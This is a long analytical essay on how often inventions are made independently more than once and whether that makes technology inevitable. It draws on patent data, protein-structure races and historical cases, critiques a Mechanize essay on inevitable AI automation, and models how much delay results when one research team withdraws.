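A change in patent rules gives some idea of how many duplicates stop when inventors learn of earlier work. The Patent Office used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent, but around 2000 it began publishing most of them after 18 months. Lück and colleagues found that this led to 5–15% fewer later applications that overlapped with pending ones. So news interrupted some duplicates, as Merton supposed, but most of the overlap continued, perhaps because many inventors don't read patents.

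### Potter's 190 inventions

Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, looked into the history of each of the roughly 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 on Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions (*How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, 2025). Checking the whole list makes it possible to calculate what share were invented more than once, though only for major inventions.

Of the inventions Potter examined, 105 (55%) had parallel work of some kind, and for 72 (38%) somebody else had succeeded or come close. Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries, none of whom knew of the others. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each built a jet engine in the 1930s.

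The other 33 cases are much weaker evidence that the inventor was replaceable. Some were serious attempts that failed. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and a metal catalyst, which was the right approach, but only Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch got it to work. Others were descriptions of a device that nobody had built. When Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948, it found that the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had patented a similar idea in 1926. Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have made a working transistor with the materials of the 1920s, and his patent had produced none in the 22 years since.

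Some of Potter's classifications are also generous. Potter counts Edison's and Swan's lamps as a parallel success, and the steam turbines of de Laval and Parsons as a multiple despite their differences. Potter mostly trusted historians on whether inventors worked independently, but excluded cases of clear copying, as well as Hancock's rubber. The count also misses rivals who left no records, which lowers it.

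The rate was higher than Potter expected, but it is well short of Lemley's "almost all". Potter found no parallel effort, not even a failed one, for 85 of the 190 inventions. Lemley allows for a few true singletons and says they often come from an accident or a mistake in an experiment, but to explain these cases, accidents would have to account for 45% of the major inventions in Potter's sample.

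The rate of multiples didn't change much between 1800 and 1970, and it was similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions. With only 190 cases over seventeen decades, random variation could easily obscure a moderate trend.

### Why the rates differ so much

The rates run from 0.02% to 55%, but they don't measure the same thing:

| Population | What counts as a duplicate | Time allowed | Share |
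|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' projects, 1966 | Someone else publishes first | One project | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures | A rival's structure comes out first | 2–6 months | 2.9% |
| New technical words | Two papers introduce the word | Same calendar year | 5.6% |
| US patents, interferences | The office decides a priority contest | While claims overlap at the office | 0.02% |
| US patents, rejections | A later application fails as not new | About ten years | At most 8% |
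| Major inventions | Someone else succeeds or nearly does | No limit | 38% |
| Major inventions | Any workable parallel effort | No limit | 55% |

Potter and Clancy both attribute much of the gap to importance, because more people work on important problems. Steel rusted everywhere, so anyone who stumbled on an alloy that didn't rust would have recognized its value.

Protein structures again provide the best evidence. Papers on structures that two teams raced for had an average of 26 citations after five years, against 17 for the others. That comparison alone could mislead, because two announcements may draw more attention to a protein than one. But Hill and Stein predicted each structure's citations from facts that scientists knew before anyone started, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted more teams, and the most popular group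 of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Hill and Stein's model in *Race to the Bottom* predicts that this crowding will make the most promising projects the most rushed and the lowest in quality.

Other fields fit the pattern. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to have lost a discovery to a rival, even among those who had published the same number of papers. More valuable patents, judging by citations, renewals and lawsuits, are also more likely to block a later application.

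Importance may not explain the whole gap between 3% and 38%, though, because Potter set no time limit. If an invention has a 3% chance each year of being made by someone else, it has a 39% chance over sixteen years, which is about the share of Potter's inventions with a parallel success. Potter's cases range from rivals a few months apart to Lilienfeld's 22 years, so part of the gap comes from counting over a longer period. To find out how much, someone would have to record the time between the inventions in each of the 72 cases.

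### If one searcher gives up

Clancy uses these rates to ask what would happen to an idea if the person working on it gave up. The calculation needs a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that someone makes a discovery, given that nobody has made it yet. If the hazard rate is *h* every year, the chance that the discovery is still unmade after *t* years is

(1 − *h*)ᵗ

Clancy assumes that a project takes a year and carries a 2–3% risk of losing to a rival. If those rivals carry on at the same rate after the scientist drops out, *h* is 2–3%, and the idea has a 54–67% chance of still being unmade after twenty years. For important ideas, Clancy tries 10%:

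| Yearly hazard rate | Unmade after 5 years | After 10 | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 22% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |

Most ordinary papers would have no replacement for decades, while most important ideas would have one fairly soon. Clancy compares knowledge to a tree whose trunk would grow back in much the same shape, but whose twigs would not. Ideas are at risk of a long delay when nobody can see their importance beforehand, as seems to have happened with Mendel's laws, which took 35 years to be rediscovered. A wait that long would happen to between a third and a half of ideas with a 2–3% chance of rediscovery each year, but to only about one in forty with a 10% chance.

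Potter doubts that this is much of a risk, because the rate of multiples was high even though the 190 inventions include some whose importance became clear only later. Potter calls this weak evidence, since nobody has separated those inventions from the rest. Like the collections of multiples, Wikipedia's timeline leaves out any valuable idea that nobody had.

The figures in the table depend on the yearly rate, which is uncertain. If a project takes two years, the same 2–3% risk is spread over twice the time, and the chance of a twenty-year gap rises to 74–82%. The protein data suggest a much lower chance, because Hill and Stein's 2.9% covers only a few months. If the usual wait between deposit and release is four months, a steady risk comes to about 8% a year, and the chance that a structure stays unsolved for twenty years is 17%. But the risk may be much higher than average in the months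 around one team's deposit, because rival teams often start when the same sample or instrument becomes available and so may finish close together.

The hazard rate can also change over decades, rising as researchers find neighbouring results or falling as a field goes out of fashion. It can also jump. In 2022 the AI company DeepMind released predicted structures for some 200 million proteins, so even a protein that every laboratory had ignored now had at least an approximate structure.

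As with the Poisson mean, using one rate for all ideas makes replacement look more certain than it is. Suppose 90% of ideas have a hazard rate of 1% a year and the other 10% have a rate of 15%. The average is 2.4%, which is within Clancy's range. If every idea had that average rate, 62% would still be undiscovered after twenty years. With the mixture, the figure is 74%, because four-fifths of the ideas with the 1% rate are still undiscovered.

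Finally, the calculation assumes that rivals behave the same whether or not the first person drops out. According to Hill and Stein, an honour system in the early days of protein crystallography kept people away from projects that others were known to have started. In a field like that, few scientists are beaten to a result, so the measured hazard rate is low. Yet if a team announced it was giving up, somebody else might take over the project within the month. A low rate can therefore mean either that nobody else is interested or that others are staying away because someone has already started.

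### Science divided by war

A more direct test is to divide a scientific community in two and see whether both halves make the same discoveries. The First World War came close to creating such a division. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and conferences with speakers from both sides largely stopped. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the share of citations going to the other side's work fell by 85%.

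They then compared the titles of papers, translated into English, to see whether the two sides kept working on the same subjects. For each paper, they found the five most similar titles from its own side and the five most similar from the enemy's. Before 1914, an American paper's title was about as similar to German titles as to other American ones. During the war, the gap widened every year. After the war, it stopped growing but didn't close.

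If the next discoveries had been obvious to anyone with the same training, the two sides' research topics should have stayed closer together. But the war also gave them different problems. Blockaded Germany needed substitutes for goods it could no longer import, so its chemists would probably have changed subjects even if every journal had arrived on time. Titles also show only what people worked on, not what they found, and four years is too short to test whether a missed discovery turns up later.

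The Cold War lasted much longer, and Borjas and Doran describe how Soviet and American mathematics grew apart during it. Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of probability in Moscow from the 1930s, and his student Vladimir Arnold started a new branch of geometry. American mathematicians did far less in these areas than the size of their community would suggest. After the Soviet Union opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a twenty-year-old puzzle to a Soviet colleague, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Americans also began to cite Soviet papers much more often.

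Newspapers are more likely to report a case like that than one in which the two sides compared notes and found the same theorem, but that happened too. Leonid Kantorovich worked out the main ideas of linear programming, a method for allocating scarce resources, in Leningrad in 1939, and George Dantzig developed it independently in the United States in 1947. Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow independently found the first "NP-complete" problems, which are as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Cook published in 1971 and Levin in 1973. These results were among the most important in their fields, and Clancy would expect to find duplicates among such results.

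Borjas and Doran's figures are hard to interpret for another reason. The arrival of Soviet mathematics strongly affected the American job market, but the total number of papers and citations hardly changed. Perhaps the most important Soviet ideas had already reached the West, or perhaps Americans had found them on their own. To tell which, Clancy suggests taking the hundred most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and counting how many had an American counterpart, but nobody seems to have done this.

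### The Old World and the New

American and Soviet mathematicians had at least learned from the same textbooks. The peoples of the Americas separated from those of Europe, Asia and Africa before anyone farmed, and the two groups had almost no contact from the end of the last Ice Age until 1492, apart from a brief Norse settlement in Newfoundland.

Both sides nevertheless took up farming and built cities, states, irrigation canals and pyramids. Both invented writing, calendars and a sign for zero, and learned to smelt copper and make bronze. This is about the best evidence there is that some inventions don't depend on any particular person, or even civilisation.

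The timing was much less regular. People were writing in the Near East by about 3200 BC, but in Mexico only in the first millennium BC. Bronze appeared in the Andes more than three thousand years later than in the Near East. Farming began at more similar dates, within perhaps two thousand years of each other. The two hemispheres had no contact, but they shared a cause: the climate had become warmer and steadier everywhere.

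Each side also lacked things the other had. Nobody in the Americas smelted iron, blew glass or made gunpowder. Craftsmen in Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, so they had the idea of a wheel and axle, but nobody there is known to have built a cart. Much of the reason is probably that they had no horses or oxen to pull one.

The Old World also lacked some inventions made in the Americas. By about 1600 BC, people in Mexico were mixing latex with the juice of a vine to make rubber balls that bounced, which Europeans first saw when they reached the Americas. Goldsmiths on the Pacific coast of what are now Ecuador and Colombia made jewellery from platinum, which melts at about 1,770°C, far hotter than their fires. They heated platinum grains with gold dust, which melted and bound the grains together, then hammered the metal into shape. European chemists didn't learn to work platinum until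 the eighteenth century.

As with the electric lamp, the agreement is best when the descriptions are broad. "Writing" appeared in both hemispheres, but Maya glyphs and the alphabet have very little in common. Two hemispheres are also only two trials, with different animals, plants and ores, so we can't tell how many of the gaps were due to missing materials and how many to chance. People in the Near East were smelting iron by about 1200 BC, but nobody in the Americas had started by about AD 1500, although iron ore is plentiful there.

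## Whether a replaceable inventor means that nobody decides

Suppose that each important inventor would soon have been replaced by someone else, which is more than the evidence shows. The argument from multiples then concludes that invention does not depend on any individual's decision. This could mean that the invention would still come if we removed any one person, which only repeats that inventors are replaceable. People usually want the argument to show that the invention would come without anyone choosing to pursue it, but that doesn't follow from inventors being replaceable.

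### Three teams, each dispensable

Take three teams, A, B and C. Any of them can make a certain invention alone, and will do so if it decides to try. Their decisions can combine in eight ways:

| Teams that decide to try | Combinations | Does the invention appear? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | Yes |
| Two | 3 | Yes |
| One | 3 | Yes |
| None | 1 | No |

Suppose all three teams try. Without A, the invention would still have come from B or C, and the same is true of B and C, so each team is dispensable. We learn this by comparing the top row with the one below it. To learn whether the invention needed anyone's decision, we have to look at the bottom row, where the invention doesn't appear. The three decisions together are necessary, although no single one is. Similarly, a candidate who wins an election by 2,000 votes would have won without any one supporter, but the voters together still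 decided the result.

Inventor A is dispensable only because inventors B and C have decided to carry on. If B and C would have given up on hearing that A had, then A's decision would have determined whether the invention was made, even though all three were able to make it. A list of multiple discoveries records who succeeded, but not what each inventor would have done if another had stopped.

Something close to this happened with supersonic airliners. In the 1960s the United States, the Soviet Union, and a British-French partnership each set out to build one. Congress stopped funding the American plane in 1971, but the other two planes still carried passengers faster than sound. The Soviet plane did so for only about seven months, in 1977 and 1978, and the British-French Concorde continued without it. Supersonic passenger service ended when Concorde retired in 2003.

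The three programmes had many of the same problems, including noise, fuel costs and too few profitable routes. A determinist could therefore say that they were always going to end as the bottom row of the table shows, because everyone was responding to the same facts. This argument, a version of which Ellul made, is more serious than the one from multiples.

### What Ellul meant by self-augmentation

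In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, Ellul used "technique" for all the methods people have rationally worked out for efficiency, in offices and propaganda as much as in engineering. He argued that technique now grows almost without decisive human intervention, and called this self-augmentation.

He describes the growth as beginning with thousands of people making small improvements to their own work. These improvements accumulate until a large advance needs only a little more effort, and by then almost anyone who worked on the problem would solve it. Each technique also makes others possible, as the internal-combustion engine led to the car and the submarine. Techniques also cause problems that only more technique can solve. Kitchen disposal units, for example, send food waste into the rivers, so engineers have to find a way to put oxygen back into the water.

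Ellul sees simultaneous discovery as a symptom of accumulated conditions largely determining what gets invented. If they do, the same invention should appear in many countries at once. His main example is atomic research. He says that Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France had reached almost the same point in 1939, and that circumstances such as the German invasions then put the Americans ahead.

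That example is weaker than it looks. Physicists everywhere were at a similar point in 1939 partly because they had just read Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann's report from Berlin of what turned out to be nuclear fission. Of the five countries, the United States tested a bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949 and France in 1960, while Germany and Norway never did. The circumstances that led to these different outcomes included decisions to invade neighbours and to spend about two billion dollars on the Manhattan Project.

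Ellul claims that decisive intervention is absent, yet he says that human beings are always necessary. In his view, "literally anyone can do the job" with the right training. This is replaceability again, and it does not affect the bottom row of the table.

But he also argues that when one method is measurably more efficient than another, people no more choose it than they choose whether 4 is greater than 3. If that were true of all three teams, none of them could have stayed out, and the bottom row would describe something that can't happen. This claim would close the gap in the argument, but it would be just as strong if every invention in history had had a single inventor, so it doesn't depend on multiples.

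Ellul himself did not claim unconditional inevitability. In a 1964 foreword he denied being a fatalist and named three things that could prove his forecast wrong: a general war, an act of God, and enough people becoming aware of the danger and determined to change course. He also thought that people had a real choice about techniques before the eighteenth century, when techniques spread slowly and varied from place to place. He was describing a particular kind of society, and he hoped the description would stir people to resist.

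### Whether choices cancel out or converge

Ellul's later book *The Technological System* contains the most defensible version of the idea. He writes that everything happens *as if* technology grew by an inner force. People do act, but their actions together produce a result that nobody intended. He compares this to a market, which has its own laws even though nobody designs it.

Inventors could be replaceable in two ways. Their choices could cancel out, so that when one researcher leaves a problem, another takes it up. Or their choices could converge, because everyone faces the same facts and picks the same option.

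Individual choices cancel out when many people make them separately. If 10,000 researchers each toss a coin to decide whether to work on a problem, the share who do will nearly always be within two percentage points of half, so individual whims make little difference to the total. If there are only three researchers, then a quarter of the time either all of them will work on it or none will. And if 10,000 researchers all depend on one agency that tosses a single coin, that will happen every time. So choices can't be relied on to cancel out in a field with a handful of teams or one main funder.

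In *The Technological System*, Ellul answers the point about funders by arguing that technology itself prompts governments to pay for research. The book's own figures fit this claim poorly. Research and development took 2.4% of the American federal budget in 1948 and 12.6% in 1965, and then funding stagnated and fell. Wars, the space race and Congress explain those swings better than any technical need does. Ellul replies that when money dries up in one field, technical growth moves to another. But if both increases and cuts in spending count as self-augmentation, no budget could be evidence against it.

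Convergence is easier to test, because different countries have sometimes made the same choice separately. *The Technological System* gives the example of nuclear reactors. The Americans chose enriched uranium as fuel, while Britain and France began with natural uranium, partly because they wanted plutonium for bombs. Ellul says that, after much expense, Britain and France had to admit that enriched uranium was the only usable fuel. They did switch, but the choice doesn't look automatic when Canada is included. Canada has generated electricity commercially from natural uranium since the 1970s, using heavy water to slow the neutrons, and has sold reactors of this type to several other countries.

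Electric power is a similar case. *technological inevitability* (2008), a post on the blog Understanding Society, describes the historian Thomas Hughes's finding that the same basic discoveries about electricity could lead to quite different machines and systems in different societies. Before the First World War, one company supplied most of Chicago, while London had dozens of small ones. Japan still runs on 50 cycles a second in the east and 60 in the west, because in the 1890s Tokyo bought German generators and Osaka bought American ones. Everyone who could afford electricity got it, so choices converged on electricity in general, but not on who would own it or which appliances would work where.

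Efficiency can determine a choice only when people agree on what to measure. A reactor can be cheap to build, cheap to fuel or good at making plutonium, and calculation can't show which of these matters most. *The Technological System* counts the American supersonic airliner as one of the rare cases in which people gave up a technical possibility. Congress had to weigh speed against noise and cost, and the Senate voted 51 to 46 against the airliner.

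### Merton's warning about the number of searchers

Believers in inevitability quote Merton more than anyone else, and he put the word "inevitable" in quotation marks. In his 1963 paper, he says that a multiple independent discovery was "inevitable", since another scientist would have made it, but only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". One of those conditions is the number of people searching.

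That is why Merton warned funding bodies against cutting duplicated work too far. He thought they might be right to cut it on routine problems, which anyone who works on them seriously can solve, but not on basic ones. Followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon were already complaining about duplication in 1828.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose each team that tackles a routine problem has a 95% chance of solving it. Cutting ten teams to one lowers the chance of a solution from practically 100% to 95%. Now suppose each team has a 20% chance with a hard problem:

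| Teams | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 89% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 1 | 20% |

With ten teams on the hard problem, there is a 62% chance that two or more will succeed. If that happens, a historian would record a multiple and could correctly say that each successful team was replaceable. But if a funder took this to mean that one team was enough, and backed only one, the chance of any solution would fall to one in five.

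Merton calls this confusion a fallacy about redundancy. "Redundant" can mean either more than strictly necessary or safe to remove. A second engine on an aircraft may be redundant in the first sense on every flight that goes well, but it still isn't safe to remove. Merton suspected that science had produced so many multiples partly because nobody was managing it efficiently, so many people ended up working on the same problems without knowing it. A better-organised system could eliminate the multiples but also lose some of the discoveries.

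### Funding, prizes and secrecy

Before any inventor starts work, people decide how many searchers there will be, what to reward and what to keep secret. These decisions can matter even when every inventor they affect is replaceable.

The integrated circuit is a doublet. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958, and Robert Noyce at Fairchild worked out a more practical version a few months later. Either man could have dropped out. But early chips were too expensive for most customers, and by a common estimate the Apollo moon programme was buying more than half of all those made in the United States in 1963. [Drago, who is mentioned below, cites Apollo's

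 purchases as a case of a government hurrying a technology along.] Without a customer who cared more about weight than price, the same invention would probably have taken longer to become cheap.

Prizes influence people who haven't yet chosen a problem. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way of finding a ship's longitude to within half a degree. By the 1760s there were two good methods: John Harrison's sea-going clock and Tobias Mayer's tables for reading the time from the moon's position. Either would have met the need alone. Parliament's offer wasn't the only cause, since sailors had wanted a solution for centuries, but a reward that size gave a clockmaker like Harrison a reason to work on the problem for decades.

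Secrecy affects who can start. *The Technological System* gives it little weight, on the grounds that any advanced country can do for itself what another has done. The physicist Leo Szilard thought secrecy mattered, and early in 1939 he asked colleagues in America and France not to publish results that bore on a nuclear chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and within days of its April paper German scientists had written to their government about the possibilities. American physicists began withholding papers in 1940, including a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. Impurities spoiled a German measurement, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much difference this made, as the Germans had other problems too.

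Secrecy also failed to hide the American bomb project from the Soviet Union. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and guessed that the research had become secret. Spies later supplied an American design, which the first Soviet bomb closely followed. Soviet scientists could surely have built a bomb without the spies, as Ellul would expect, but the 1949 bomb is poor evidence of how soon they would have done it.

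### Inventions that came late

Many believers in inevitability hold that invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist. Inventions that seem to have come late are evidence against this only if their prerequisites existed much earlier. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven toy in the first century, but Heilbroner points out that a useful steam engine also needs large, accurately made cylinders, and even Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton had trouble fitting a piston to one. Hero's toy therefore doesn't show that the Romans missed an opportunity to build a useful steam engine.

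It is harder to find a missing prerequisite for the flying shuttle. Weavers used to pass the shuttle, which carries the thread, through the loom by hand, and wide cloth needed two weavers. In 1733 John Kay patented a shuttle on small wheels that one weaver could send across by jerking a cord. It needed wood, cord and a little metal. Europeans had been weaving on similar looms for about seven hundred years, and cloth was one of their largest industries, so the materials and the incentive had long existed.

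Anaesthesia, another famous multiple, came late as well. In 1800 the chemist Humphry Davy wrote that nitrous oxide seemed capable of "destroying physical pain" and might be useful in surgery. Ether had been known since the sixteenth century. Yet surgeons went on operating on conscious patients for more than forty years after Davy's suggestion, until the four Americans on Kroeber's list took up ether or nitrous oxide. Their discoveries may have coincided because laughing-gas shows and ether parties had become popular, and people there could see that someone who got hurt hadn't noticed. Several people can therefore make the same discovery at about the same time because something prompted them all, even if it could have been made much earlier.

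In *Technocalvinism*, the writer Luke Drago asks why people in Mexico, who made wheeled toys but had no animals to pull carts, didn't build wheelbarrows or handcarts for their paved roads, one of which ran for more than sixty miles. This is a good question, and European history strengthens it, since Europeans had carts for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common there in the Middle Ages. Drago's other example, that the Incas loaded llamas instead of harnessing them to carts, is weaker because the llamas were in the Andes and the wheeled toys were in Mexico, and nobody is known to have had both.

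These cases show that "quickly" isn't a general rule, but they are hand-picked, so they don't show how often inventions come late. "Quickly" probably fits best where many well-funded people are searching for the same thing, which again makes speed depend on how many people decide to look.

### The Mechanize essay, step by step

*The future of AI is already written*, the October 2025 essay from the founders of Mechanize, puts most of these ideas into one argument. Barnett and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

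1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, in a "tech tree" that nobody designed.
2. Technologies appear soon after they become possible, as simultaneous discoveries show.
3. Isolated societies arrive at the same technologies, so there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
4. Societies can hold back a technology that has good substitutes or slow benefits, but they can't forgo one that gives quick, overwhelming advantages.
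5. AI that replaces workers gives such advantages, and in the long run will outcompete AI that assists them.
6. So full automation is coming, and the only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to start it.

Inventions depend on earlier ones, but this limits the order in which they can appear much less than it seems to. Nobody could make a telescope before grinding lenses, but ten inventions that depend on lenses and not on one another can appear in any of 3,628,800 orders. Drago makes the same point about computer security, where there is no reason in principle for tools of attack to come before tools of defence.

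Barnett and colleagues add a recent case to the familiar ones to show that technologies arrive promptly. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. That is fast, but many well-funded people were looking for such a technology. They also quote Merton's view that singletons are the cases that need explaining, but omit the conditions he attached to inevitability two years later.

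The evidence from isolated societies falls well short of showing that problems often have one efficient solution, because these societies' inventions are most alike when we describe them broadly. Heilbroner, who was sympathetic to determinism, quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan's count of 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive. Heilbroner took such clusters as a sign that inventions have common causes, but they also suggest that people who want to fly have some choice about how to do it.

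### Cloning, nuclear power and the bomb

The argument depends most on its fourth step, because only that step is about what happens when people try to stop. Barnett and colleagues consider two technologies that people seem to have stopped. They say countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and dams did the same job for nearly the same price. They say human cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a real competitive advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little.

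Both explanations are plausible, but they leave a lot of room for choice. France built enough reactors to get most of its electricity from them, while Austria finished one and, after a referendum in 1978, never switched it on. If countries can differ that much wherever substitutes exist, choice plays a large part in technology, because most technologies have substitutes. Human cloning is harder to judge. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a person may be possible, but the demand is small and the medical risks are high. We can't easily tell how much of the abstention is due to laws and how much to lack of interest.

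Barnett and colleagues' example of a technology without substitutes is nuclear weapons, which many countries developed despite efforts to stop them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Many of the countries without bombs rely on an ally that has them, so restraint isn't the only reason they have none. The world as a whole didn't forgo nuclear weapons, but most countries that could probably have built them chose not to, so the example doesn't show that nobody can forgo a technology with overwhelming military advantages.

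Drago objects that the argument has become impossible to refute. If people develop a technology, its advantages must have been decisive, and if they don't, its advantages can't have been. This objection would be fair if nobody could measure the advantages beforehand. To make the claim testable, Barnett and colleagues would have to say in advance which technologies have decisive advantages and how long a restriction must last to count against the claim.

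### Two replies

Drago calls the essay's outlook "technocalvinism", after the doctrine that God has settled who is saved before anyone is born. His main positive argument is that people have steered technology before. Governments subsidised wind and solar power for years before either could compete on price, and now both often can. (Drago says renewables supply close to half of all electricity, but the figure for the world was about a third.) He also cites decisions behind the present AI boom. For example, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and donors backed OpenAI without expecting a return.

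These cases show that decisions changed which technologies came first, and probably when they arrived, but not that anyone could have kept solar panels or language models from ever existing. Drago mostly doesn't claim that anyone could have. He wants developers to build AI that assists people before AI that replaces them. His observation that AI agents were still clumsy in 2025 quickly became outdated, so the case for building assistive AI first now has to rest on what people want to buy or what laws require.

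Drago also argues that talent is scarce enough for individuals to matter, and mentions a billion-dollar offer Meta reportedly made to one researcher. But if being a few months ahead of its rivals were worth more than a billion dollars to a company, it might pay that much for someone the world could replace within a year. The offer reflects the researcher's value to Meta, which can be large even if the researcher makes little difference to when the technology arrives.

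*Water Above the Ocean* is a reply by a self-described technodeterminist blogger, who thinks a society's methods of production largely shape its politics. The blogger accepts that technology has a direction, but points out that the world still has lakes and glaciers even though water runs downhill. Britain was bound to lose its empire, the blogger argues, but it mattered a great deal that Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully while the partition of India displaced millions. The blogger doesn't want America to stop AI development alone, and worries about people who will die if useful technology comes late, but also argues that speeding up leaves everyone less time to prepare and that whoever does it should defend that choice instead of calling it inevitable.

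This seems right, and the Mechanize essay's own conclusion supports it. If a company can hasten automation, its decisions affect when automation arrives, and so do the decisions of people who decline to join it.

Belief that an invention is inevitable can also affect whether it gets made. Suppose each of the three teams would rather stop if the other two stopped, but carry on if either of them carried on. If all three expect the others to carry on, all three will, and each can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change nothing. If all three expect the others to stop, nobody makes the invention. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the belief that AI will transform society creates this kind of pressure to develop it first. They trace part of it to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that superhuman machines would give such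 an advantage that people would do anything to build them first. Vinge meant this as a prediction, but anyone who believed it had a reason to start early.

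## How much time is gained when one team holds back

A team that gives up an invention may still delay it, even if rivals can also make it. A simple model gives a first estimate of the delay. Nuclear fission is a good test of the model because physicists in several countries argued in 1939 and 1940 about whether to withhold their results, and many of their letters and cables survive.

### Equal teams

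Suppose that *N* teams are working on the same invention, and that each has the same hazard rate λ, which stays constant until it succeeds. A team working alone then needs 1/λ years on average. In any short period, *N* teams are *N* times as likely as one to produce a success, so the first success takes 1/(*N*λ) years on average. If one team withdraws before the start, this rises to 1/((*N* − 1)λ), and the delay is the difference:

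1/((*N* − 1)λ) − 1/(*N*λ) = 1/(*N*(*N* − 1)λ)

The table gives the results for teams that would each need two years on average, so that λ is 0.5 a year.

| Teams | Average wait | Wait if one withdraws | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| 10 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months | 8 days |

The delay shrinks quickly as more teams join, because each team makes up a smaller share of the total effort and the larger total effort already makes the wait short.

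Each team that withdraws also delays the invention by more than the one before it. In a field of four, the first team to withdraw adds two months to the wait, the second adds another four, and the third another twelve. If the fourth withdraws too, nobody makes the invention while all four hold back.

Economists have long used the same set-up to study patent races. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) introduced a model in which each of several identical firms pays for a random completion date, and the firm with the earliest date wins the prize.

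### The gap between first and second

The two-month delay in a field of four is an average. Three times out of four, the team that withdraws would not have come first, so the invention arrives exactly when it would have anyway. In the remaining case, the team would have won, and the runner-up needs another eight months on average from that point. Averaged over all four cases, the delay is a quarter of eight months, or two months.

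The dates in a list of multiples show only how long the world would have waited if the actual winner had dropped out. For the aluminium process that was two months, the time between Hall's discovery and Héroult's. But nobody in 1885 knew who would win. If Hall and Héroult had equal chances, a decision by either to give up would have had an even chance of causing a delay, so the expected delay was half the expected gap between them.

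One observed gap is also a poor guide to the average. If the average is eight months, then under the model 22% of gaps will be shorter than two months and another 22% will be longer than a year.

Averaging many gaps would remove this noise, but the result would be biased because news of the first success stops some of the runners-up. Suppose the gap would average eight months if every team kept going, but news spreads after six months and the remaining teams quit. Historians would see only the gaps shorter than six months, which would average 2.6 months, and would record the other 47% of the races as singletons. Short gaps between known co-discoverers therefore make discoverers look more replaceable than they were.

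The full gap does matter to a team that already has a result and is deciding whether to publish it. If the team is first, keeping quiet delays the news until somebody else finds and publishes it. Most of the decisions about fission were of this kind.

### When one team is ahead

Teams are seldom equal. Let Λ be the total of all the teams' hazard rates, and let *s* be the withdrawing team's share of it. The average wait rises from 1/Λ to 1/((1 − *s*)Λ), so the delay is

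*s* / ((1 − *s*)Λ)

This is again the chance that the team would have won, *s*, times the average wait for someone else, 1/((1 − *s*)Λ). If the whole field would succeed in six months on average, the delays are:

| Share of the team that withdraws | Delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20 days |
| 25% | 2 months |
| 50% | 6 months |
| 75% | 18 months |
| 90% | 4½ years |

A dominant team can gain far more time by holding back than a minor one can, but it can't easily tell how much. The delay is four and a half years if its share *s* is 90%, and nine and a half if it is 95%. Nobody can observe *s* directly, because it is a share of the chance of success, which may differ a lot from a team's share of the staff or the money. It is also easy to overlook rivals that work in secret, or to imagine ones that don't exist.

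### Past work and bottlenecks

The model's least realistic assumption is the constant hazard rate, which means that a team in its third year is no closer to success than it was on its first day. As Doraszelski (2003) points out, what a firm has learned from past research makes no difference to its current efforts in such a race.

That is wrong for a long construction job, though it may be roughly right for a search in which any idea might suddenly work. Suppose each team will need between 18 and 30 months, with every duration in that range equally likely. The average is still two years, but the first of four teams now finishes after 20.4 months on average, and the first of three after 21. If one of the four withdraws, that gains 18 days instead of two months. With two teams, one withdrawal gains two months instead of a year. When everyone follows a known route at a similar speed, rivals finish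 close together, so holding back gains little.

A bottleneck shared by all the teams has a similar effect. Suppose nobody can finish before the twelfth month because everyone is waiting for the same machine, though they can do the rest of the work in the meantime. The average wait is 12.8 months with four teams and 13.8 with three, so a withdrawal gains one month, half the gain in the simple model. But if the team that withdraws was the one building the machine, everybody has to wait until someone else builds it.

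### Spillovers and rivals' reactions

Teams also learn from one another. Say that team A leads a field of four, and that the other three each need two years on average if they can read A's results but three years if they can't. Team A needs two years either way. It can then stop working, stop publishing, or do both:

| What team A does | First success by anyone | First success by a rival |
|---|---|---|
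| Works and publishes | 6 months | 8 months |
| Works but keeps its results secret | 8 months | 12 months |
| Shares what it knows, then withdraws | 8 months | 8 months |
| Withdraws and shares nothing | 12 months | 12 months |

With these numbers, secrecy or withdrawal alone delays the invention by two months, and doing both delays it by six. The last column matters to a team that doesn't mind the invention itself but fears what a particular rival would do with it. Of the two choices, only secrecy slows that rival down.

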